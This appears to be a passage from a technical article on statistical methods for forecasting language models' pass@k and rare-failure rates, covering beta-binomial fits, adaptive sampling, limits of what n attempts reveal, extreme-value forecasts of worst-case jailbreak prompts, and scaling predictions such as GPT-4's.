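Between k = 1 and k = 10, the failure rate falls from 0.5 to 0.073, suggesting an exponent of about 0.84. A line through those points forecasts a failure rate of 0.0016 at k = 1000. The true value is 0.0093, six times as high, because by then the slow term makes up nearly all of the failure rate. Fitting only the largest available values of k would help, but an evaluator with ten attempts per problem has none above k = 10.

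Some curves do not follow a power law. In one set of jailbreaking tests on Meta's Llama 3 8B, every harmful prompt succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that the failure rate fell faster than any power law. A power law fitted to the early points would have understated the attacker's chances.

### Sorting success rates into bins

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the difficulty distribution instead. Fitting a beta distribution directly to the observed success rates, c/n, fails when some problems have no successes, because their observed rate is exactly zero, where the beta density is usually either zero or infinite. The evaluator can't tell how small the success probability of each of these problems is, but can count them, and grouping the observed rates into bins makes use of that count.

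1. Compute c/n for each problem.
2. Set the top of the distribution, θ, to (n + 1)/n times the highest observed rate. An ordinary beta distribution extends up to 1, but on a hard benchmark even the easiest problem may have a success probability of only 0.1 or 0.01.
3. Divide the range of success probabilities into bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, with a lowest bin that starts at zero, and count the problems in each.
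4. Find the a and b for which a beta distribution, scaled to run from 0 to θ, makes those counts most probable.
5. Average (1 - p)^k over the fitted distribution to get the failure rate at k.

They used the fitted distribution mainly to estimate the exponent of the power law, and Kazdan and colleagues later extended the method to forecast pass@k itself.

To test the method, Schaeffer and colleagues generated synthetic data with a known exponent, then applied both the distribution fit and the line fit to smaller and smaller samples of problems and attempts. The relative error in the exponent was about ten times lower with the distribution fit, and the line fit needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much inference compute to do equally well. The advantage held when the data came from a different type of distribution than the one being fitted. They also compared the two methods on real data,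 using all of the recorded attempts, and the exponents for the Pythia models on MATH agreed closely. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't test forecasting, because no attempts were held out to predict.

Kazdan and colleagues object to how the method sets θ. The formula resembles one for the upper limit of a uniform distribution, and nobody has shown that it suits a scaled beta distribution. It also depends entirely on the easiest problem. If a model solves one problem in all ten attempts, θ comes out as 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. Kazdan and colleagues worked out how to fit θ together with a and b, but found that including θ didn't improve the forecasts.

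They also found that the bins bias the fit. In a simulation, they drew 10,000 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and made 100 attempts at each problem. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, overstating the number of very hard problems. Consistent with this bias, the method underestimated pass@k at large k on real data. They attribute the bias to the width of the bins at small values. Treating c/n as the true success probability is a further weakness. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, in which case it goes into the lowest bin with problems that may be a thousand times harder.

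### Fitting the success counts directly

The replacement that Kazdan and colleagues propose has no bins and never computes c/n. It assumes that each problem's success probability comes from a Beta(a, b) distribution and that the number of successes then follows from n independent attempts. Together these assumptions give a beta-binomial distribution for the counts:

chance of c successes in n attempts = C(n, c) B(a + c, b + n - c) / B(a, b)

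Here B(x, y) is the beta function, Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). For Beta(0.5, 0.5) and ten attempts, the formula gives a 17.6% chance of no successes, 9.3% of exactly one and 6.1% of exactly five. A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, because the formula covers a count of zero.

1. Record n and c for each problem. The number of attempts may differ between problems.
2. Compute the chance of each problem's count for trial values of a and b, and multiply these chances together. The product is the likelihood.
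3. Search for the a and b that give the highest likelihood.
4. Compute the forecast from the fitted a and b.

The forecast in step 4 has a closed form:

failure rate at k = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k))

A program should add and subtract logarithms of the gamma function, because Γ(x) overflows double-precision floating point once x exceeds about 171. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Each problem enters the likelihood once, through its own count, so this method avoids the line fit's correlated points and unequal variances. Levi had earlier modelled pass@k with a beta distribution, which Kazdan and colleagues credit as their inspiration.

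The closed form applies the same distribution to every problem, including those the model has already solved. For a fixed benchmark, an evaluator can also use the results on each problem. After c successes in n attempts, a problem's distribution becomes Beta(a + c, b + n - c). With a = b = 0.5, a problem still unsolved after ten attempts has about a 30% chance of remaining unsolved after another 100.

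In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues study estimators that combine a problem's record with a fitted distribution in this way. On three sets of programming problems, they found that adding a separate share of problems with p = 0 was particularly informative when many success probabilities were close to zero. A beta distribution alone can't represent such a share, so the failure rate it forecasts always approaches zero as attempts increase.

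### A small error in the exponent

For large k, the forecast falls as k^(-a), so everything depends on how well the evaluator has estimated a. Holding b at 0.5 and changing a from 0.5 to 0.4 has this effect on the forecast failure rate:

| Fitted a | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.0056 |
| 0.4 | 0.556 | 0.238 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.015 |

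At k = 1000, the lower exponent leaves twice as many problems unsolved, and the ratio keeps growing with k. The exponent has an even larger effect on the number of attempts needed. Reducing the failure rate to 1% takes about 3,200 attempts per problem if a is 0.5 and about 28,000 if a is 0.4.

An error of this size is easy to make. With 128 problems whose success probabilities are drawn from Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimate of a has a standard error of about 0.056 even if the evaluator knows those probabilities exactly, so 0.4 and 0.5 are less than two standard errors apart. Having only a few attempts per problem adds to the uncertainty. A forecast should include a range, which an evaluator can get by repeating the calculation with other values of a and b that fit the counts nearly as well.

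### Trying the hardest problem next

The hardest problems determine the forecast, so attempts at easy ones contribute little. Learning whether a problem's success probability is 0.25 or 0.75 hardly changes the forecast for k = 1000. Kazdan and colleagues therefore make each attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the problem with the fewest attempts, and settle any remaining ties at random.

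The rule first gives every problem one attempt, then cycles through the unsolved ones. A solved problem gets another attempt only after every problem has at least one success. If even one problem is impossible, the solved problems are never attempted again.

On a large benchmark with difficulty distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5), an average of ten attempts per problem is enough for nearly 80 rounds, because most problems drop out early. The hardest problems therefore get nearly 80 attempts each instead of ten, with the same total number of attempts.

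Stopping after a success distorts a plain success rate but not the beta-binomial fit. The rule selects the next problem using only results already in the data, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't depend on a or b. The same values of a and b therefore maximise the likelihood. Kazdan and colleagues show that, as the budget grows, the fit approaches the beta distribution that best matches the true success probabilities. The forecast can be wrong if no beta distribution matches them well. The line fit and the binned fit can't easily use such data, because both rely on the same number of attempts at every problem.

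A theorem in the same paper gives some support for concentrating on hard problems. If the evaluator simply puts c/n into the formula for pass@k, the random error is smallest when the number of attempts at each problem is proportional to

√(p (1 - p)^(2k - 1))

This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1000. A problem with that success probability should get about 29 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.005. On the test data, the rule came much closer to this allocation than equal sampling did.

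However, the theorem applies to an estimator other than the beta-binomial forecast, and using it directly would require knowing p in advance. It also assigns no attempts to a problem with p = 0, while the rule gives such problems the most. An evaluator who doesn't know p needs those attempts to find out whether an unsolved problem is impossible or merely hard.

Kazdan and colleagues show this with 100 synthetic problems, half with a success probability of 0.3 and half impossible, so the true pass@1000 is 0.5. With equal sampling, the unsolved problems still looked solvable and the forecasts were too high. With the rule, the forecasts quickly approached the true value.

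Kazdan and colleagues found that the sampling rule helped most when difficulty was spread evenly or when a few problems were much harder than the rest. If most problems are hard, few drop out, so the rule divides the budget in nearly the same way as equal sampling. On their real datasets, they could not easily separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the beta-binomial fit.

### Tests against 10,000 attempts per problem

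For their main test, Kazdan and colleagues reused attempts on MATH and CodeContests that Brown and colleagues had recorded. They added jailbreaking attempts on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where a harmful answer counts as a success. Each dataset had 10,000 attempts per problem from three to six models. They hid most of the attempts, forecast pass@k from the rest, and compared the forecasts with pass@k computed from all 10,000.

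The line fit and the binned fit used attempts spread evenly across problems, while the beta-binomial fit used attempts allocated by the rule. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts for 128 problems, an average of about 78 each. The beta-binomial forecasts stayed closest to the true curves. The line fits often exceeded 1, and the binned fits were too low at large k. On MATH, the beta-binomial method had the smallest error for almost every budget and k tested.

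The errors on real data appear in charts rather than tables, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly. For some models, the mean squared error was more than ten times lower than with the older methods, which makes a typical error at least three times smaller. Mean squared error can also make important errors look small. If the forecast pass@1000 is 0.962 and the true value is 0.982, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the forecast number of unsolved problems is about twice the true number.

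The results make a good case for the whole package of beta-binomial fit and adaptive sampling over the binned fit. They are weaker evidence against a line fitted to -log(pass@k), given the formula that Kazdan and colleagues used for the comparison. The test also can't show how well any method forecasts beyond k = 10,000, and 10,000 attempts can't measure success probabilities much below 0.0001. Kazdan and colleagues note that large AI companies need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher but can also afford far more attempts, and that power-law fits may then become more useful. (The next section covers independent checks of beta-binomial forecasts.)

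### Reading the exponent from successive rounds

Meir and colleagues estimate the tail exponent from their reset-and-discard procedure, which makes one attempt at each unsolved problem per round and drops the problems it solves. Until every problem has a success, this is the same schedule as the hardest-problem rule. If the success probabilities follow Beta(a, b), the expected share of the remaining problems solved in the next round is a/(a + b + r) after r rounds. Therefore

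problems remaining / problems solved in the next round ≈ r/a + (a + b)/a

Plotting this ratio against r gives a straight line with slope 1/a. This works even if the distribution isn't a beta distribution at the start, as long as its tail follows a power law, because the distribution for the problems still unsolved then approaches a beta after several rounds. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the slope gave an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01, the same as a direct estimate from the failure rate at large k. Meir and colleagues used only the first 15 rounds, because so few problems are solved in later rounds that the ratio becomes very noisy. They also averaged over many reshufflings of 100 recorded attempts per problem, so a single run would give a rougher line. The method didn't work for two stronger models because they solved almost every problem within a few rounds.

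### The worst case over many new prompts

All of these methods forecast more attempts at the same kind of problem. A developer worried about misuse may instead want to know how likely the worst prompt among the millions that users send is to produce a harmful answer. This depends on the opposite end of the distribution, where that probability is highest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this worst case with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

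Jones and colleagues first measure p, the probability of the harmful behaviour, for each prompt in a small test set. They convert each p to a score, -log(-log p), and keep the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, at the top end. They fit that line and extend it to smaller shares. For example, the score that only 1 in 100,000 prompts would exceed is an estimate of the highest score to expect among 100,000 prompts.

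The line means that -log p for the worst prompt is a power law in the number of prompts. If the worst prompt has p = 0.000001 among 100 prompts and p = 0.0001 among 1000, the tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied -log p by two thirds. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again, which gives p = 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on four Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all of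 the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler method 72%. This difference is important because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Since the line depends on only ten prompts, the forecast can change a lot with the choice of test set. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which would not be true if attackers adapted to the model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because it can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. Measuring the probability of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, which takes many samples when harmful answers are rare.

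*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of attempts needed. The method alters a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then samples from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, it weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts, and 500 attempts were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models.

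Angell and colleagues also use these estimates to forecast the worst case. If a share G of prompts has a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of x new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 - G^x. With G = 0.999 and 1000 new prompts, that chance is 63%. They tested the formula on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

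This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the unseen set was only a little over twice as large and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. If no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, counting prompts gives G = 1 and a forecast of no risk for any number of new prompts. Forecasting further than that requires a fitted tail like the one Jones and colleagues use, with the better estimates of p as its input.

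## What a fixed number of attempts cannot reveal about larger k

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each problem on a very large benchmark, and half of the attempts succeed. Every problem may have p = 0.5, or the model may always solve half the problems and never solve the others. The data would look the same either way, however many problems the benchmark had. But pass@10 is 0.999 if every p is 0.5, and only 0.5 if the model never solves half the problems.

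A second attempt at each problem would show whether every p is 0.5 or half of the problems are certain and half impossible. Both attempts would succeed on a quarter of the problems in the first case and on half of them in the second. But some other distributions of p can't be told apart with two attempts, or even with three or 64.

### What n attempts determine

The j-th moment of the difficulty distribution is the average of p^j over the problems. The first moment is pass@1. Since p^j is the chance that j attempts all succeed, the j-th moment is also pass^j. An evaluator can estimate it from n attempts for any j up to n. In the example above, the first moment is 0.5 for both benchmarks, while the second moment is 0.25 for one and 0.5 for the other.

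Multiplying out (1 - p)^k and averaging over the problems gives the failure rate in terms of moments:

failure rate at k = 1 - k m₁ + C(k, 2) m₂ - C(k, 3) m₃ + ... ± m_k

Here m_j is the j-th moment of the difficulty distribution, so the failure rate at k depends on the first k moments. Singh and Singh prove that success counts from n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments. These counts therefore fix pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, they generally confine it only to an interval, and adding more problems with n attempts each doesn't narrow that interval to a single value.

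*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (Ye and Bickel, 2021) traces the result to a 1963 paper by Henry Teicher.

For a problem with success probability p, the chance of c successes in n attempts is C(n, c) p^c (1 - p)^(n - c), which contains no power of p higher than p^n. The average of this chance over all problems therefore depends only on the first n moments of p. So two benchmarks with the same first n moments produce the same counts, apart from sampling noise.

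Singh and Singh construct two such benchmarks with different pass@k. The first has success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second adds a small multiple of a Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1 to that density, which leaves the first n moments unchanged. For n = 1, the added term is a multiple of 6p² - 6p + 1, which moves problems from the middle of the range to both ends without changing the average. For every k above n, the added term changes the average of (1 - p)^k, which is the failure rate over k attempts, and so changes pass@k.

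The differences can be large. Suppose each problem gets three attempts, and equal numbers of problems have zero, one, two and three successes. At least three very different benchmarks fit these counts exactly.

| Difficulty distribution | Failure rate at k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half at p = 0.211, half at p = 0.789 | 0.250 | 0.047 | practically 0 |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
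| 1/6 at p = 0, 2/3 at p = 0.5, 1/6 at p = 1 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

At every k above 3, the top and bottom rows give the extreme failure rates among all distributions that fit the counts. The even spread is Beta(1, 1), so a beta-binomial model would fit these counts perfectly and forecast a failure rate of about 1% at k = 100, but the true rate could be anything from practically zero to 17%.

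The same limit applies to majority voting. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, calculated that when each answer is either right or wrong, results from two attempts per question confine the accuracy of a three-attempt vote to an interval at most 12.5 percentage points wide. If single-attempt accuracy is 50% and successes on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the interval is 4.5 points wide for three attempts but 90 points wide for an unlimited number.

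### Exceptions and assumptions

Some counts do determine the whole distribution. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give the example of many coins flipped twice each. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the other half land once each way, almost every coin must be fair, because the first two moments show that the variance of p is zero. In the same way, four attempts per problem would identify the benchmark in the top row of the table. The average of (p - 0.211)²(p - 0.789)² depends only on the first four moments of p, and it is zero only if every p is either 0.211 or 0.789.

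Ye and Bickel describe another exception, in which the evaluator already knows that p takes only K different values. In that case, 2K - 1 attempts per problem are enough to find them. Three attempts would then be enough for the top row, but only because the evaluator had ruled out the other two rows in advance. Assuming a beta distribution, which Ye and Bickel call common practice, also rules out other distributions in advance.

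The theorem also treats the problems as random draws from a large source and uses only the overall counts. On a fixed benchmark, each problem has its own p, and the full distribution of its success count over many repeated runs would determine that p. In practice, an evaluator sees one count per problem, and repeating the run means making more attempts, so the theorem is still a good guide to what a single evaluation can show. The theorem doesn't cover the hardest-problem rule of Kazdan and colleagues, which varies the number of attempts between problems. But Singh and Singh argue that the rule can't remove the limit by itself, because it also stops after a finite number of attempts.

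More attempts per problem reduce the uncertainty gradually. Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated difficulty distribution as the average difference between its sorted success probabilities and the true ones. With t attempts per problem, every method has an error above 1/(4t) for some distributions, no matter how many problems there are. For t = 64 this bound is about 0.004, whereas the problems that matter most at k = 1000 have success probabilities near 0.001. Tian and colleagues' method achieves an error within a constant multiple of the bound, but the number of problems needed to guarantee this grows exponentially with t.

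### Recalculating four real cases

To see how wide the intervals are in practice, Singh and Singh used the public data from Brown and colleagues, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p, worked out the exact distribution of counts that n attempts would give, and then calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1000 that fit those counts.

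| Model and benchmark | Measured failure rate at k = 1000 | Interval from n = 16 | Interval from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

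With 16 attempts, the upper limit is 1.5 times the lower one on CodeContests and over 2,600 times the lower one for the larger model on MATH. For the smaller model on MATH, pass@1000 could be anywhere from 83.2% to 99.9%. With 64 attempts, the width of the intervals on MATH is only about 3% of the failure rate, and the other two intervals are too narrow to show. But 64 attempts don't guarantee narrow intervals. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the upper limit is still 22% above the lower one.

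These intervals leave out sampling noise because they assume an unlimited supply of similar problems. A real evaluation of 128 problems, even with 64 attempts each, would leave more uncertainty. Singh and Singh chose the four cases to contrast different kinds of benchmark, and they make no claim about how common wide intervals are.

The width of the interval depends on the easy problems as well as the hard ones. Problems with p between 1/k and 1/n, which look almost impossible in n attempts but are easy enough to be solved in k, are a useful warning sign, but they don't determine the width alone. Singh and Singh built benchmarks with the same nine hard problems and varied only the 119 easy ones, all with p of at least 0.2. At n = 16, the upper limit ranged from about 2 to 27 times the lower one. At n = 64, all of these intervals were narrower than about 0.01% of the failure rate. The easy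 problems affect the width because each moment is an average over the whole benchmark, so the counts don't cleanly separate easy problems from hard ones.

GSM8K is the clearest case. At n = 64, its entire failure rate at k = 1000 comes from one problem in this band, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the other 126 more than 20% of the time. (The public data has 127 problems, presumably because it leaves out the one with the wrong answer key.) A problem with p = 0.2 has less than one chance in a million of failing 64 times in a row, so nearly all counts of zero or one come from the hard problem. The exact ratio between the frequencies of those two counts determines its p, so the interval shrinks to almost nothing.

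In practice, an evaluator would have only one such problem and could not measure this ratio. If p = 0.0013, there is a 92% chance that all 64 attempts fail. That chance is 53% if p = 0.01 and 100% if the problem is impossible, so the evaluator couldn't tell from 64 failures which kind of problem it was.

### Problems with no successes

The recalculation sets p to zero for every problem that the model never solved. This matters most on CodeContests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of the 140 problems. Some of these may be impossible, for instance because of faulty tests, but others may have a p well below 0.0001.

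Singh and Singh therefore repeated the calculation with a common correction, the Jeffreys prior, which replaces c/n with (c + 1/2)/(n + 1). An unsolved problem then gets p = 0.00005 instead of zero. This lowers the failure rate at k = 1000 on CodeContests from 71.3% to 67.8%, and about three of those 3.5 percentage points come from the 87 unsolved problems.

The choice between uncorrected and corrected rates matters far more at larger k. At k = 100,000, a problem with p = 0.00005 has a 99.3% chance of being solved at least once, while one with p = 0 has no chance. The 87 problems alone would make the failure rate at least 62% with the uncorrected rates, but would add less than half a percentage point with the corrected ones. Ten thousand attempts per problem don't show which rates are closer to the truth.

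### How the beta-binomial forecasts did

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the counts expected from 64 attempts and compared its forecasts with the measured failure rates. Both columns below use the Jeffreys correction, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model and benchmark | Measured failure rate at k = 1000 | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
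| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

On MATH and CodeContests, the forecasts were somewhat too pessimistic. The CodeContests forecast looks more accurate against the uncorrected rate of 71.3%, but this is partly because unsolved problems are counted as impossible.

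On GSM8K, even the lower end of the measured range is more than 85 times the forecast, and the middle value is about 210 times. The treatment of unsolved problems can't explain this, because the model solved every problem in the data at least 13 times. The cause is the shape of the beta distribution, which has only two parameters. Fitting them to the 126 problems with p above 0.2 leaves almost no weight near zero for the remaining problem.

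Adding a separate share of impossible problems to the model, which Kazdan and colleagues also tried on other benchmarks, probably wouldn't fix this case. All 64 attempts at the hard problem usually fail, so the model would treat it as mostly impossible. The forecast would then be about 0.7%, more than three times the true value.

The beta-binomial model put pass@1000 at 99.999% when it was actually about 99.8%. That error hardly affects a benchmark score, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how many attempts it would take to solve the last problem.

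### Judging a forecast by held-out attempts

Kazdan and colleagues accept that difficulty may not follow a beta distribution. They defend their forecasts by pointing to how closely the predictions matched results on held-out attempts.

That is the right kind of evidence, and Singh and Singh accept it too. An interval from 83.2% to 99.9% is correct but not very helpful. For the same model on MATH, the beta-binomial forecast from 64 attempts was 91.3%, about two points below the measured value. A forecast with a good record on similar benchmarks is more useful than the interval alone.

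However, that record may not hold on a benchmark with a different spread of difficulty, as the GSM8K case shows. Distributions with very different failure rates can fit the same counts perfectly, so a close fit cannot replace a check against held-out attempts. The record also stops at the largest k tested, which was 1000 for Kazdan and colleagues. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar check at k = 4096, in which forecasts of the difference between two models had error ranges about ten times as wide as the difference itself.

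Claims about the tail exponent are even harder to check. Schaeffer and colleagues could measure the error of their estimate only on synthetic data, because nobody knows the true exponent for a real benchmark. For any fixed number of attempts n, Singh and Singh construct two smooth difficulty distributions, with exponents of 1 and 2, that produce identical counts. In their example with n = 64, the two failure rates differ by less than 1% at k = 1000, but by a factor of about 12 at k = 100,000. A forecast can therefore be accurate at k = 1000 even if its exponent is wrong.

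### Reporting pass@k beyond n

Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, intervals and model-based forecasts separately. An evaluator with n attempts per problem can do this as follows.

1. State n, the largest k of interest, the settings and the kind of problems the claim covers.
2. For k up to n, report the standard estimate with its error bars.
3. For larger k, report an interval that doesn't assume a shape for the difficulty distribution.
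4. Give any forecast separately, and name the model behind it. Show how the forecast changes if unsolved problems count as impossible or as merely very hard.
5. Test the forecast on held-out attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, for example, fit the model to 16 of them and compare its forecast for pass@64 with the direct estimate. This tests a fourfold extrapolation, so it says little about k = 10,000.
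6. If an important decision depends on the result, make k attempts per problem.

The simplest interval for step 3 needs only z, the expected share of problems that remain unsolved after n attempts. For any k of at least n,

z^(k/n) ≤ failure rate at k ≤ z

The upper limit holds because more attempts can't increase the failure rate. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality and is exact when every problem has the same p. If z is 0.331, the failure rate is between 0.110 and 0.331 at k = 2n, and between 0.012 and 0.331 at k = 4n. For much larger k, the lower limit is nearly zero, so only the upper limit is useful.

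Since z is an estimate, the evaluator should first calculate its 95% confidence interval with the Clopper-Pearson method for proportions. The lower end of that interval replaces z in the formula on the left, and the upper end replaces z on the right. Singh and Singh tested this on 20,000 simulated evaluations for each of their four cases, and the resulting range always contained the true failure rate. The range is valid for any difficulty distribution, but it is wide.

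The narrower intervals in Singh and Singh's recalculation use all of the counts. Computing them requires specialised software, because ordinary 16-digit arithmetic failed on all four cases at n = 32 and n = 64. The calculation also treats the count distribution as known exactly. Singh and Singh describe how to allow for sampling noise but haven't yet implemented the method, so the intervals should be labelled as excluding that noise.

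For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a report could look like this:

| Result | Attempts per problem | Failure rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate at k = 16 | 16 | 33.1% | independent attempts |
| Simple bound at k = 1000 | 16 | 0% to 41.7% | problems drawn at random |
| Interval from all counts at k = 1000 | 16 | 0.09% to 16.8% | exactly known count distribution |
| Beta-binomial forecast at k = 1000 | 64 | 8.7% | difficulty follows a beta distribution |

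The simulations typically produce the simple bound. The measured failure rate at k = 1000 is about 6.7%, which is inside both intervals and two percentage points below the forecast.

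## Predicting a larger model's pass rates from smaller models

Before starting months of training, a developer may want to predict how many problems a new model will solve. Sampling an existing model more times doesn't provide this prediction, because the new model will have its own success probability on every problem. The developer can instead train a series of smaller models in the same way, measure their pass rates and extend the trend. But small models solve hard problems so rarely that there may be no visible trend to extend.

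### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began.

OpenAI predicted the mean log pass rate, which is the average of log(p) over the problems, rather than pass@1. On the three-problem benchmark with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001, pass@1 is 0.184. The mean log pass rate is -3.53, which corresponds to a geometric mean success probability of 0.029. If the model becomes twice as likely to solve the hardest problem, pass@1 rises by only 0.0003, but the geometric mean rises by 26%. The mean log pass rate can therefore show progress on hard problems long before pass@1 does.

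OpenAI found that this quantity approximately followed a power law in training compute:

-(average of log p) = A C^(-r)

Here A and r are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. If a model never solves a problem, its estimated log pass rate for that problem is minus infinity, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

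OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and made a separate forecast for each. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that small shortfalls look large on the -log(p) scale when a model solves nearly everything. If the forecast is 0.99 and the true pass rate is 0.97, -log(p) is about three times the predicted value.

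The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that a pass rate can follow a trend across a thousandfold increase in compute. But outsiders can't repeat it, because the report doesn't disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute. The forecast also covers only single attempts. The 15 excluded problems make up 9% of the benchmark, and a forecast of pass@k at large k would depend mostly on problems like those.

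### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to openly predict a larger model's pass rates from smaller models, as OpenAI had done in private. They studied emergent abilities, where small models score about zero on a task and larger ones suddenly do well, and suspected that many of these jumps come from measurements that are too coarse. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the lowest score above zero is 0.6%, so a model whose true pass rate improves from 0.001% to 0.1% will usually score zero both times.

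Their method, PassUntil, samples attempts at a problem until r succeed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success probability is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model had not yet succeeded r times.

They also explained why the pass rate should follow a smooth curve. To write a correct answer, a model has to produce a series of correct tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose that the loss on each of these tokens falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with the same exponent α for every token and no floor. Adding up the losses then gives

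-log(pass rate) = c N^(-α)

This assumes that one correct answer is far more likely than all the others, which is doubtful for programs. The formula still shows how smooth progress can look like a jump. In this example, α is 0.5 and the smallest model's -log(pass rate) is 10.

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -log(pass rate) | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Pass rate | 0.005% | 4.2% | 37% | 73% |

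The second row falls by the same factor at every step. In the third row, the smallest model seems to have no ability, and most of the improvement comes in the last two steps.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. They predicted the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter models from those of the models with up to 1.5 billion. They made one forecast from the benchmark average and another by fitting a curve to each problem and averaging the predictions. When a small model solved a hard problem too rarely to fit a curve, they used its loss on the correct answer instead, after measuring how loss related to pass rate on easier problems.

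| Task and training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In the first row, the forecast from separate problems differed from the measured rate by only 0.05% of its value. That precision must be partly luck, because one or two successes per problem are too few to measure the rate so exactly. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, the same method's forecast was 19% too high. The target model was also close in scale to the models in the fit, with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest model and about 2.6 times the training compute.

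The estimate r/K is too high on average because sampling stops at a success. With r = 1 and a true success probability of 0.00001, the estimate is about eleven times too high. This factor is largest for the weakest models, so pass rates appear to improve more slowly with model size than they do. With r = 2, the estimate is about twice too high for any small probability, and an evaluator can remove the bias by using (r - 1)/(K - 1) instead.

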